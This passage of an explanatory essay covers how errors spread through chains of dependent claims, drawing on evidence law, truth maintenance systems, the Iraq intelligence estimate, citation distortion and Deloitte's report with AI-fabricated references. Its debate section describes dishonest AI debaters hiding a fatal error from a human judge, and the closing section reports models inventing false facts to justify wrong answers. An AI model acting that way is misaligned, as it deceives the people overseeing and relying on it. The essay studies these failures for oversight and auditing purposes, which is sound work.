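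The 0.39 is the chance that every claim on the route is true, which is lower than the chance that C10 is true. The town might need a new deck even if C2 is false. To find the probability of C10 itself, the auditor also has to estimate how likely each claim is when the claim before it is false. If that figure is 0.3 throughout, then:

$$P(C4)=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3=0.66$$

If each claim depends only on the one before it, repeating the calculation gives a probability of truth of 0.70 for C6, 0.72 for C7 and 0.73 for C10. This probability rises along the chain even as the support falls. The rise comes from the 0.3, which is the auditor's own background belief about bridges and has no grounds in the report. An auditor who wants to know how much support the report's argument from C2 provides should use 0.39, while a council about to spend money also needs an estimate of the probability of truth.

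A second route can restore some of the lost support. If the builder's quotation gives C7 independent support worth 0.5, C7 is left without support only when both routes fail:

$$1-(1-0.44)(1-0.5)=0.72$$

C10 then rises from 0.39 to about 0.65. This increase assumes that the routes to C7 are independent. If the builder had priced the repair believing that the deck dated from 1988, the quotation would fail whenever C2 did. If the quotation still gave 0.5 support overall and the routes were otherwise independent, C7 would have support of only 0.57.

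Some routes cannot be combined this way. Tillers (2010), in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"*, reprints notes from his 1983 revision of Wigmore's treatise on evidence. In one note, he imagines two lines of argument about an accident, each of which requires the accident to have happened at a different time. The bridge report would have the same problem if one route to C7 required the cracks to come from age and the other required them to come from poor concrete, because evidence for either route would then count against the other.

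### Evidence that passes through an uncertain fact

The usual measure of how far a statement should change someone's mind is the *likelihood ratio*, not the product. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

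Schum studied what he called *cascaded inference*, in which evidence bears on a question only through a fact that is itself uncertain. Let H be the hypothesis that the deck is worn out, and E the claim that it dates from 1988. Suppose E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. If we knew E was true, we would multiply the odds on H by 9.

The auditor does not know E, only that a source reports it. Call the report E\*. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), blame much earlier confusion about witnesses on a failure to keep the fact and the report apart. Suppose the source reports E with probability 0.8 when E is true and 0.2 when E is false. A report can then come about in two ways, correctly or by mistake, and the auditor has to add them:

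$$P(E^*\mid H)=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

$$P(E^*\mid \text{not }H)=0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2=0.26$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. Someone who began with even odds on H would reach 90 percent on learning E, but only 74 percent on reading the report. If $h$ is the chance of a correct report and $f$ the chance of a mistaken one, the general formula is:

$$L=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,(h-f)+f}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,(h-f)+f}$$

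When $h$ equals $f$, the ratio is 1, so a model that is equally likely to write "1988" whether or not the deck dated from 1988 gives the auditor no evidence, however sensible the sentence looks. With a source like the one above, the ratio can never exceed $h/f$, which is 4, even if E would settle the matter completely.

Small doubts about a source weaken the strongest evidence the most. Suppose E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.001 if H is false, a likelihood ratio of 900. If the source reports correctly 99 percent of the time, whether or not E occurred, the ratio falls to about 81. Tillers takes this point from Schum's work and uses it to argue against the common legal practice of multiplying probabilities along a chain, which would suggest that a 1 percent doubt weakens the evidence by about 1 percent.

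Unusual facts also need better sources. Schum and Martin note that a fact with probability 0.40 if a hypothesis is true and 0.10 if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 4, as does a fact with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. The two facts would be equally strong evidence if they were certain. But if the source reports each fact with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the ratio falls to 1.7 for the more common fact and 1.09 for the rarer one, because most reports of the rarer fact are mistakes.

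All of this assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether E is true, whether H is true makes no further difference to what the source reports. This assumption can fail if, for example, local news stories about worn-out bridges dwell on their age. A model may then be more likely to invent an early date for a worn deck than for a sound one. If the chance of a mistaken report is 0.2 for worn decks and 0.1 for sound ones, the ratio rises from 2.8 to 4.4, because an invented early date is now itself evidence of wear.

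Schum and Martin found that, under conditional independence, a weak link does the same harm anywhere in the chain. In the example, swapping the two links, so that the fact has 0.8 and 0.2 and the source has 0.9 and 0.1, again gives 2.8. Under the same assumption, if each step favors the next, the first favors the last. Without it, the first may not favor the last even if every step favors the next. An old deck is more likely than a new one to have had an overhaul, and an overhauled deck is more likely to be in good condition, but it doesn't follow that old decks are in better condition than new ones, because age also affects condition directly. An auditor who compares each sentence only with the one before it would accept the conclusion that old decks are in better condition.

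A different mistake is to treat repeated reports of the same fact as separate evidence. If two independent sources of the same quality both report E, the correct ratio is 5.8. Multiplying 2.8 by itself gives about 8, which is too high because both reports bear on H through the same fact. A third report raises the ratio to 7.9, where multiplication would give 23. Further reports cannot raise it past 9, the ratio for E itself, and a second source that copied the first adds nothing. When Schum and Martin asked people to weigh a body of testimony as a whole, they tended to count repeated testimony twice and sometimes treated a contradiction as support. People did not make these mistakes when they judged the small steps separately and a formula combined their answers.

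Finding a basis for $h$ and $f$ is harder. In the Sacco and Vanzetti case, a factory worker named Peiser said he had seen Sacco from a window when the shots were fired. A colleague testified that Peiser had dived under a workbench. There are no statistics on Peiser's accuracy, but the colleague's testimony is a reason to set $h$ and $f$ close together. Schum argues that such judgments should rest on ancillary evidence of this kind. The auditor has none for C2, so the 0.6 is little more than a guess.

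### The rule against inference upon inference

Courts had a rule of thumb for this problem long before anyone worked out the formula. The classic American statement of the rule is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ross*, from the October 1875 term. Ross owned 31 bales of cotton in Rome, Georgia, when Union troops captured the town in May 1864, and he later claimed the money from their sale. Soldiers had moved the bales to a warehouse by the railroad. All the cotton in the warehouse went to Kingston at some unknown time. Some cotton from Rome passed through Kingston to Chattanooga before August 19, and on that day 42 bales arrived in Chattanooga from Kingston. The government sold those 42 bales in Nashville.

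A lower court presumed that Ross's bales were among the 42. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's judgment for "piling inference upon inference", and said that no inference is reliable if its premises are uncertain. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had used nearly the same words in 1860. Arithmetic supports the Court's reasoning, at least in this case. If three guesses about the cotton's route each had a 70 percent chance of being right, all three would be right only about a third of the time.

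The Court contrasted this with an earlier case in which some of the bales sold at the far end carried the owner's mark. The mark was separate evidence that entered the argument near the conclusion, after most of the uncertain steps. Tillers says the usual account of how doubt builds up along a chain leaves out this kind of evidence.

Wigmore thought the rule against basing one inference on another was a fallacy. In a passage quoted by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Cora Pub, Inc. v. Continental Casualty Co* (1980), he gives the example of a murder defendant whose gun is found discharged. People infer that he fired it, and from that they infer that his bullet killed the victim. He says people reason the same way in science and everyday life. *Cora Pub* concerned a Miami restaurant that burned down while it was losing money. The insurer had to argue first that someone had set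 the fire and then that the insured company was behind it. The court let the argument go to a jury. It quoted one of its own judges, who had called the rule "legalese fustian" in 1965, and reasoned that most accepted inferences can be divided into smaller ones, so a strict rule would make circumstantial proof virtually impossible.

The rule survives in some states, in different forms. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals (2004), a court may draw several inferences from one piece of evidence but may not rest an inference on another inference. In argument-diagram terms, this allows divergent support but forbids serial support. It would rule out nearly any research report. Florida's milder version for civil cases allows a further inference only if the first one excludes every other reasonable explanation.

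Florida's version would stop an argument that began with C2, but it applies only to the start of a chain. Even if C2 were certain, four steps at 0.9 would leave C10 with support of 0.66, and seven such steps would leave it below one half. Wigmore's own position, as Tillers reconstructs it, was that no single link has to meet a fixed standard, as long as all the evidence together, including evidence on other routes, proves the final point to the required degree.

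The result of a rule that counts inferences also depends on how someone divides them. In *O'Malley v. Ranger Construction Industries, Inc* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2014), a driver who lost control on a wet highway sued the company resurfacing it. The trial judge counted three stacked inferences: that there was standing water in the lane, that the car hit it, and that this caused the crash. The appeal court counted only one, that standing water caused the crash. Multiplying probabilities has the same problem. A step rated 0.9 falls to 0.73 if an auditor splits it into three parts and gives each 0.9. Each part would have to be about 0.97 to keep the total at 0.9, so an auditor who splits a step needs a new estimate for each part.

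Courts can also mistake convergent evidence for a chain. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2001) reversed a burglary conviction in which the jury had heard that a screen door made a noise, wind chimes sounded and a lit light bulb went out, and that a witness then saw the defendant on the next lot. The court called this a stacking of inferences. But the door, the chimes and the bulb each separately suggest that someone was there, and only the inference that this person was the defendant depends on them. A better objection is that the door and the chimes could have had a common cause, such as a gust of wind. In 2025 the Florida District Court of Appeal described the difference fairly when it repeated an earlier ruling's praise for prosecutors who had assembled evidence "like pieces of a puzzle" instead of stacking it.

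### Programs that remember their reasons

Probabilities help an auditor before a claim is checked. If the claim fails, the auditor has to remove whatever depended on it and keep the rest. AI researchers automated that job in the 1970s with *truth maintenance systems*, programs that store each belief with the reasons for it. Jon Doyle built an early general-purpose one at MIT and published the standard account in 1979. He later preferred the name "reason maintenance", because such a program tracks what follows from what and cannot itself establish what is true.

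For the bridge report, the program would store "C2 and C3" as the reason for C4, and "C4 and C5" as the reason for C6. If C7 also rested on the builder's quotation, it would have two stored reasons. When the auditor withdraws C2, a simple version of the method temporarily marks C4, C6, C7 and C10 as unsupported. It then restores any of these claims that still has a complete reason. It restores C7 first, because of the quotation, and then C10.

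Marking all four first prevents claims from surviving only because they support each other. Suppose the report had also said that the deck must be past its service life because the cracks come from age. C4 and C6 would then each be a reason for the other. If the program only checked whether each claim still had a reason, both would survive the loss of C2. Instead, the program unmarks a claim only when its support leads back to something outside the loop, so it removes both.

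The program can also follow the stored reasons backward. If the town's record of the 2011 replacement contradicts C4, the program can trace C4 to C2 and C3 and leave the other claims alone. Doyle (1978), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, calls this dependency-directed backtracking and reports that it performs far better than traditional backtracking, which typically undoes the most recent choice first. In this example, the method narrows the search to C2 and C3 but cannot determine which is false.

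In 1986 Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, published a version that stores every set of starting assumptions under which a belief holds. With the quotation included, C10 would have two sets, one containing C2, C3, C5 and C8, and the other containing the quotation and C8. The auditor can see, without withdrawing anything, that C10 still holds without C2 but not without C8. But the number of sets can multiply. A conclusion that needs ten premises, each with two alternative sources, has 1,024 sets.

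On a rival view of belief revision, people don't have to record their reasons, and when a belief turns out to be false, they should make the smallest change that leaves their beliefs consistent. In the bridge report, they would correct C2 and drop C4, since both conflict with the 2011 record. C6, C7 and C10 don't contradict the new date, so they could stay, and the council would replace a 2011 deck for reasons that no longer hold. Recording reasons is clearly better for tracing errors.

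However, these programs record each reason as they use it. A language model's report has no such record, so somebody has to reconstruct the arrows from the text, which leads to disagreements. The classic programs also treat a belief as either in or out, so they can't give C2 a value of 0.6.

### Which claim to check first

An auditor with limited time can combine the probabilities with the arrows. Let $p_i$ be the chance that claim $i$ has a fault of its own, $d_i$ the number of its dependents, and $t_i$ the time it takes to check. Until the auditor reaches an original error, readers go on trusting everything that rests on it, so the aim is to keep that misplaced trust short. Take two claims that are next to each other in the queue. Checking $i$ first delays $j$ by $t_i$, at an expected cost of $p_j d_j t_i$. Checking $j$ first costs $p_i d_i t_j$. Claim $i$ should therefore go first when:

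$$\frac{p_i d_i}{t_i}>\frac{p_j d_j}{t_j}$$

If all checks take equally long, the order depends only on $p \times d$, the chance of a fault times the number of dependents. The table assumes a 0.05 chance of a fault in each claim with a source and 0.1 in each inferred claim:

| Claim | Chance of its own fault | Dependents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 |
| C4 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
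| C3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| C6 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| C7 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C8 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| C10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

C2 ranks first by a wide margin, even though C3 has just as many dependents. For an inferred claim such as C4, the auditor should use only the chance that the inference itself is faulty. Using the full doubt about C4 (0.46) would give it a score of 1.38 and put it just behind C2. But most of that doubt comes from C2, and checking the maintenance record would settle it.

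The time term can change the order considerably. A clerk can look up C2 in minutes, but checking the step to C6 may require drilling into the concrete and waiting for a laboratory. C6 would therefore drop well below C5, which only requires opening the inspection report.

The score has some obvious gaps. C10 gets a zero, though the last step could be faulty too. Counting each claim among its own dependents fixes that. The score also treats all dependents as equally important, when the council mostly cares about one. It ignores the possibility that a claim has a second route of support. With the builder's quotation in the report, the failure of C2 would bring down only C4 and C6, so C2 should score 0.8. The scores also change as the work proceeds. Once C2 has failed, C4 has already lost its support, and a fault in C3 would withdraw nothing more. Finally, the ranking carries no guarantee about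 the errors that remain, unlike the statistical filters researchers have built for mathematical reasoning.

### Arguments with no single bad step

The checking order works well on the bridge report because the doubt is concentrated in one claim. But suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being sound. The chance that every step is sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, so the argument probably contains an error, though no single step looks suspicious. Even if the auditor learned that there was an error, the chance of a fault in any particular step would rise only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. An auditor following the checking order would start at the beginning of the chain, because early steps have more dependents, but the error is no more likely to be there.

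Barnes and Christiano found a harder version of this while testing *debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. In debates they ran between people, described in *Debate update* (2020), a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might limit both debate and a related method of breaking hard questions into easier ones.

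Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a large number is prime by dividing its possible factors into thousands of ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. The number is not prime, and fast tests can prove this without finding any of its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one of the claims is false, but finding which one means finding a factor, which can be far harder. The dishonest debater may not know where the error is either. A judge who expects the honest debater to identify the false claim will side with the dishonest one.

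A dependency graph is little help here. It can show that the conclusion depends on every claim, which is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't distinguish between the claims. The auditor may have to decline to accept the conclusion without being able to identify an original error, and ask for a shorter argument or an independent one.

In a later proposal, *prover-estimator debate*, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives each of them a probability and does not have to say which is false. The prover then has to challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. For the 100 steps, an honest estimator can put each at 99 percent and the whole at 37 percent. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot reliably show that any of those estimates is wrong. Under certain assumptions,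 an honest debater can provably win without using much more computation than the opponent.

The main assumption is *stability*, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. This makes an honest prover's job harder. Suppose that all 100 steps are true and an estimator gives each a probability of 99 percent. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, an error that is very hard for the prover to demonstrate. The estimate for the true conclusion would stay at 37 percent unless the prover could find an argument that did not need so many steps to hold at once.

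## Case reports of false claims traced through written reports

In the bridge report, an auditor can see every claim and work out its premises in a few minutes. Auditors of real documents have to reconstruct the premises from footnotes, files and interviews, often after people have acted on the conclusions. A US Senate committee did this for an intelligence estimate about Iraq, and a neurologist did it for a claim in the medical literature. An Australian university researcher and a government department did part of it for a report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The first two cases didn't involve language models, but Deloitte used them to shorten a passage and complete its footnotes.

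Cases like these show that a faulty claim can reach a document's conclusions, and that someone with enough access can trace it. They don't show how often this happens, because auditors mostly examine documents that somebody already suspects. Error counts from research agents' ordinary work are better evidence of how often models go wrong. The cases also don't show whether models are more prone to this than people, which would require comparing the two on the same tasks.

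### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

In October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programs. They wrote that Iraq had begun to produce chemical weapons again and might hold up to 500 metric tons of chemical agent, a large part of which it had added within the past year. By July 2004 nobody had found such weapons, as PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) noted. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), published that month, the committee traced the judgment back to a truck. Drawn as a chart, with each line resting largely on the one below it, the argument looks like this:

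```
Iraq has renewed production and stocked up to 500 metric tons
 `-- Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002
      `-- A specific tanker truck is a possible sign of chemical
          or biological weapons activity
           `-- The truck was present
```

The Senate Intelligence Committee called this *layering*, which it defined as building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without substantial new reporting. It accepted that analysts often have to work this way, but objected that the agencies had not carried forward the uncertainty of the earlier judgments. The agencies first called the truck a "possible" indicator and said Iraq "may" have been moving weapons, but they ultimately concluded that Iraq had renewed production. Their confidence rose as they added inferences, when it should have fallen because each inference added its own doubt.

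The agencies hedged their estimate of the stockpile's size, admitting that they had "little specific information" about it and writing that Iraq probably had at least 100 tons and possibly 500. But readers could not tell from this that the claims about the stockpile and renewed production both rested on the same judgment about weapons being moved. Anyone who took them as two separate signs of a growing program would have counted the evidence from the truck twice.

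Finding the chain took a year. In June 2003 the agencies gave the Senate Intelligence Committee about 15,000 pages of assessments and the source reports behind them. Staff read these to see how analysts had reached each conclusion, and asked for more material where they found no support. They later asked for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' view. In all, they received over 30,000 pages and interviewed more than 200 people. The staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, tried to set aside postwar findings until they had finished with the prewar material.

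The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff judged whether the evidence supported the prewar estimate of Iraq's weapons before asking whether the estimate was true. The committee left the comparison with postwar findings to a second report, *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). Keeping the two questions separate is good practice for any auditor because it protects against hindsight, although staff who knew that nobody had found the weapons probably couldn't forget it entirely.

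The agencies' judgment about biological weapons went wrong in a different way. They wrote that all key parts of Iraq's program were active and that most were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. This judgment rested mainly on a belief that Iraq had mobile production vans. Most of the reporting on the vans came from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, to whom US agencies had no direct access. The American officers handling the contact mostly translated his reports and passed them on. The chain was short and led back to a source, so an auditor looking only for unsourced claims would have missed the problem. Schum's distinction between a fact and a report of it is more useful here, because the agencies had little basis for judging how reliable the reports were.

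The Senate Intelligence Committee also found a circular argument. Analysts explained the lack of clear evidence of active weapons programs by saying that Iraq was hiding them. The evidence of a vigorous effort to hide weapons was also unclear, but it seemed plausible to anyone who already believed in the weapons. A truth maintenance program would have removed both beliefs because neither rested on firm evidence outside the circular argument. After returning to Iraq in November 2002, United Nations inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons site at Amiriyah and found no sign of such work. Analysts dismissed this contrary evidence, attributing it to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

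Haste probably made layering more likely. An estimate typically took three to six months, but the agencies produced this one in under three weeks. The officials in charge started with language from existing papers, and the estimate built on twelve earlier assessments. They did not send the draft to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that managed the work told staff that such experts would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

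It is unclear how common layering was. The committee refers to "a few significant instances" in the heading of its conclusion on the subject, but in the text below it calls the chemical and biological cases two of many, and it gives no count. It rejected most of the estimate's major judgments as overstated or unsupported, but it did not reject the whole document over the bad chains, and it accepted the judgments on ballistic missiles as reasonable.

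Some of what the committee asked for later became a formal requirement. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for all the agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. The 2015 version also requires them to explain how a judgment would be affected if an assumption behind it proved wrong. This comes close to requiring analysts to identify what depends on a claim, though they don't have to map the chain of dependent claims.

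### How a hypothesis about muscle became a fact

A claim can gain strength as it passes between authors who have never met. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one such claim through the medical literature. It concerned beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The claim was that muscle fibers in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, also produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established, and it influenced which treatments researchers tried.

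Greenberg started with 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the claim. He copied out what each paper stated and which papers it cited in support, which gave him 675 citations. He sorted the papers by whether they contained relevant experimental data, and the citations by whether they supported the claim, criticized it or were neutral. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with data. The resulting network is close to a dependency graph, but its points are whole papers and its arrows run from the citing paper to the cited one.

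Only ten of the papers at the center of the analysis reported data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, all from one laboratory. Two of these probably reported mostly the same data, and none of the four gave figures for how many muscle fibers were affected. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected fibers and seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibers. Two more came from the laboratory that produced the supporting papers, and reported that related molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

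The four supporting papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Greenberg found no paper that rebutted the contrary data; later authors left it out. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find such errors by charting one document at a time. For many of the later papers, a chart would show the claim supported by a citation that leads to real data. The auditor would need to know about the missing papers, just as the French magistrates needed to know about a green car that was not on their chart.

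Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supporting citation paths (chains of citations leading from one paper to another) grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were 21 critical citations, which formed 28 paths. The path count can make support look stronger than it is, because a few citations can form many paths. Suppose there are five generations of three papers each, and every paper after the first generation cites all three papers from the generation before. The 36 citations form 243 paths from the newest papers to the oldest, all ending at the same three papers. In the real network, 95 percent of the paths passed through four review articles by a single research group. These reviews contained no new data on the claim, so citing them added no evidence.

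Greenberg calls this growth without data *amplification*. He also found authors citing papers for things that the papers did not establish:

| Greenberg's term | What authors did | Extent in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Three citations of one paper as confirming the claim led to 7,848 supporting paths |
| Dead-end citation | Cited papers that did not address the point | 9 of 37 citations for a claim that beta amyloid builds up early in the disease |
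| Citation transmutation | Cited a hypothesis as a fact | Found among the 27 papers that made the same claim about timing |
| Back-door invention | Presented abstracts as full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts, in seven papers |

The diverted paper found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, so "confirmed" was at best an exaggeration.

The claim about timing is the clearest example of a hypothesis becoming a fact. In an early paper, researchers suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. Murphy and Golde cited that paper in 2006 when they stated as fact that the deposits come before a particular kind of damage to the fibers. Nobody had tested the hypothesis in between. Greenberg found the same problem in a funding application to the US National Institutes of Health, where the applicants treated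 early build-up as a fact to justify studying beta amyloid. They cited one paper that gave it as a hypothesis and another that called it likely and cited the first. Both citations therefore led back to one hypothesis, which was called likely and then treated as a fact without any new data.

Eight of the nine grant applications Greenberg obtained contained citation bias or invention. He asked for 27, and the nine he received seemed to be the ones most relevant to the claim, so they don't show how common the problem is in grant applications generally.

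Greenberg also simulated balanced citation by altering the network so that every supporting statement also cited the critical papers available at the time. He then ranked the papers with a method that search engines use to find authoritative web pages, and five of the six critical papers now ranked as authorities. This supports his view that selective citation gave the claim its authority, although the ranking only roughly models what scientists would have believed.

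He did no experiments on muscle and did not conclude that the claim was false. Given his evidence, a careful author would have to go back to describing the timing of the build-up as a hypothesis and report the contrary data beside the main claim. His choice of topic also matters, because he picked one claim for its importance to patients. People could also reasonably classify some of the statements differently.

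Software could pick out the most influential papers in the network, but someone had to read them to find out which contained data and where a hypothesis had been restated as fact. Even careful reading can miss which paper an author relied on. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* uses the term "invisible triangular citation" for cases where an author learns about a study from a second paper but cites only the original study. If the second paper had distorted the study, its error would spread with no citation linking the error back to that paper.

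*Micropublications*, a later proposal that builds on Greenberg and Toulmin, would let authors cite individual claims in a machine-readable form and link each to its evidence. Readers could then look up an author's grounds for a statement without repeating all of Greenberg's work. But the format would still depend on authors honestly reporting what they relied on.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

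In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that can suspend or cut job seekers' welfare payments when they miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte issued a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report in July. The work cost A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025).

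Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published report and listed about 20 errors. According to Above the Law, he became suspicious when he saw a citation to a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. The book did not exist, and Rudge caught the error because he knew the field. Department staff had looked at the footnotes shortly before Deloitte delivered the report. In emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, they listed 12 faults, all broken links or problems with page numbers. The reference to Crawford's supposed book had no link, so a check of links would not have caught it.

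After a journalist asked in August about the errors, the department checked each reference in both documents. It marked more than 40 entries in the Final Report for review. Many had only small faults, such as a wrong date or a misspelled name, but staff could not find several of the cited books and articles.

Deloitte had also invented a quotation from a court case in which Deanna Amato challenged an automated welfare debt. The report attributed two sentences about the burden of proof to "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name was Davies, and the journalist pointed out that her orders did not contain those sentences or any paragraphs with those numbers. The case number in the report belonged to an unrelated migration case.

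Deloitte first proposed to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. It gave a fuller explanation on September 2, in a letter to the Department of Finance. Deloitte (2025) wrote that at the end of the review, its staff had given AI tools a finished summary of the Amato case to shorten, along with a source list and draft citations to complete. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform that runs on OpenAI models. Staff then reviewed the output but corrected only some of its errors.

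Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte had never told her department AI had caused the errors. Rishniw (2025) asked Deloitte to return its final payment of A$97,587.11. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized and accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review processes.

Deloitte delivered a corrected report on September 26 with its recommendations unchanged. According to an *Australian Financial Review* article in the AI Incident Database, Deloitte had deleted the references to nonexistent works attributed to Crawford, two references to a nonexistent paper attributed to the Swedish professor Björn Regnell, and the invented court material. *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* notes that 127 of the 141 entries in the original reference list remained.

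### Whether Deloitte's findings stood

In its September 26 letter to Rishniw, Deloitte said the corrections did not "impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations". That would be true if nothing in the findings relied on the false items, or if the parts that did had enough other support.

The invented law book probably did not affect the main finding of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), because it has little bearing on how a computer system applies penalties. According to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement by the Australian welfare advocacy group ACOSS, Deloitte could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully. Deloitte's report lists its evidence as including legislation, an evaluation of the computer system, internal documents and interviews with staff.

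The concern about lawfulness also had support from outside Deloitte. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that on November 27, 2024, almost a month before the department hired Deloitte, department staff told the Ombudsman about potentially unlawful payment cancellations. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* reports that the Ombudsman later found that cancellations under the framework had not been lawful. The two reviews are not fully independent, because both used information from the department. But under the earlier rule, the Ombudsman's finding gives the concern a second group of premises, so the concern would still have support even if Deloitte's legal footnotes were worthless. The finding gives no such support to Deloitte's recommendations on how to redesign the system.

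Those recommendations are harder to assess. One was to build the computer system from separate modules. To justify this, Deloitte cited an article by the law professor Terry Carney under a title that Carney had not used. According to the journalist's query that Rishniw forwarded, the real article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because a modular system could make it easier to treat people individually. That may be a good argument for modules, but Carney did not make it. If the query was right, this was what Greenberg calls citation diversion, and correcting the article's title would not fix it.

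The replacement references raise a similar doubt. Deloitte had cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system. Its suggested replacement, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' list of references, is a real article by Adams on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. If a sentence stays the same when its source changes that much, it probably wasn't based on the source. It may have had other good grounds, in which case the findings could still stand, or it may never have had any.

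Deloitte's account of how the errors arose supports the first possibility. If its staff had finished the analysis before they used AI on the citations, the false items came too late to influence it. However, the *Statement of Assurance* lists academic literature among the kinds of evidence behind the review, and one of its two examples is the invented book attributed to Crawford. An outsider would need the earlier drafts and the original source list to check Deloitte's account.

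The published report's footnotes connect sources to sentences, but nothing systematically connects those sentences to the findings, so readers can't reliably tell from the text which findings depended on a given source. The department's own check recorded whether each reference was accurate and where it appeared, but not what point the report had used it to prove or whether the source supported that point. Staff also applied the check inconsistently, flagging a wrong report number in three footnotes but marking the same number as accurate in two others.

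Rudge said that nobody could trust the recommendations. That is too strong for the finding on lawfulness, but so is Deloitte's blanket assurance. Deloitte could have listed the premises of each finding and shown which ones remained after the deletions, but its letter contains no such list. Deloitte did send the department marked-up copies showing its edits, headed "Not for distribution", but those would show only which words had changed, not which findings had relied on them.

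Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw the review behind the September version, and the firm described that review as comprehensive and independent, but it missed some errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version with a further corrected one on February 3, 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

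## Experiments that provoke or plant an early error

Researchers either ask questions that lead a language model into an early mistake or write a mistake into its text themselves, and then let it continue. They can measure the harm directly by comparing the result with what the same model writes without the mistake, and they can repeat the test thousands of times. Case reports rarely allow such a comparison. For example, nobody can rerun Deloitte's review with correct footnotes to see whether its findings would change.

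### Answering first and explaining afterward

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues provoked errors with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step. In the first set, the model had to say whether a number was prime. In the second, it had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. In the third, it had to say whether 12 one-way flights listed in the question connected two cities. The right answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two. To justify a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to make a specific false claim, such as naming a factor, a senator or a flight that did not exist.

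GPT-4 gave its answer in the first token 96 percent of the time, and ChatGPT 98 percent. GPT-4 got 83 percent of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60 percent, and both models justified every wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session. GPT-4 identified 87 percent of them as false and ChatGPT 67 percent. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked separately whether that was Hale's college, it answered no and correctly named Bowdoin.

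The model's rejection of the false claim in a new session is evidence that the error came from commitment to its earlier answer, not from a lack of knowledge, because a model that lacked the facts should have accepted the claim there too. On the number and flight questions, the first token was probably little better than a guess, since theoretical work suggests that networks of this type can't solve such problems in one step. Once "Yes" or "No" was in the text, the model wrote the rest of its answer to fit it.

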